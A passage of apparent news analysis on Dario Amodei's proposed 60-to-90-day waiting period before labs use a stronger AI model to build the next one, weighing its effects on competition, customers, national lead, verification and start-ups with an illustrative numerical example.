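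In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for a binding rule that would make a company with a much more capable new model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A government agency could extend the wait, but the company could still sell the model to the public meanwhile. Another part of the proposal could delay release by letting regulators block models that fail mandatory tests.

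Anthropic had been promoting a much weaker bill in Congress the month before, according to Tech Trenches. Under the leaked draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The November essay named no bill or sponsor for the waiting period. On the day it appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence, but gave no numerical threshold or means of enforcement. Both were still proposals at the start of December.

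A common wait removes most of the penalty for waiting alone. Suppose a company is ten weeks ahead of its only rival and earns an extra $20 million for each week in which it alone sells the better model. (The figures are invented, and future money is discounted at 10% a year.) A six-week wait before release then has these effects:

| | Leader's head start | Value of the head start today |
|---|---|---|
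| Nobody waits | 10 weeks | $200 million |
| Only the leader waits | 4 weeks | $79 million |
| Each company waits before its own release | 10 weeks | $198 million |

Waiting alone costs the leader $121 million, while the common rule costs it $2 million. Gan's common rule slows the race for much the same reason. However, the leader has to wait first, and the follower would then gain by not waiting in turn. The leader therefore needs to believe that the rule will still bind the follower ten weeks later, which is easier if the rule is a law than if it is a promise.

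The larger cost falls on customers, who all get the better model six weeks later. If each of the million customers in the earlier example values the product at $3 a week, the delay costs them $18 million in total, or less if they already have an older model that is nearly as good.

Companies not bound by the rule gain on those that are. How much they would gain from Amodei's waiting period depends on how much of the research AI does. If a 75-day wait delayed each new generation of models by the full 75 days, an American lead of six months would disappear within three generations. If a new model made research only 20% faster, each wait would delay the next generation by 12.5 days, and the lead would last nearly 15 generations. The rule therefore slows laboratories most when their models do most of the research, which is when Amodei thinks people most need time to check them. Slowing the leading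 laboratory may also slow its followers, to the extent that they learn by distilling its models.

Amodei wants to protect the American lead with limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation. The New Indian Express describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that casts doubt on this approach. In the model, when the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up, the follower stops only if it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, and a chip shortage doesn't have that effect. By that reasoning, showing China evidence of dangerous incidents might do more than restricting its hardware.

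Compliance with a waiting period is also hard to check. A data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, and Anthropic has argued that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but only in countries that admit them.

Of the companies the rule covers, the richest can most easily handle the testing and paperwork. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale, while a start-up trying to reach the frontier would face the same requirements with a fraction of that money. Amodei would apply the law only to developers at or near the frontier, so a small firm would be exempt until it became good enough to compete.
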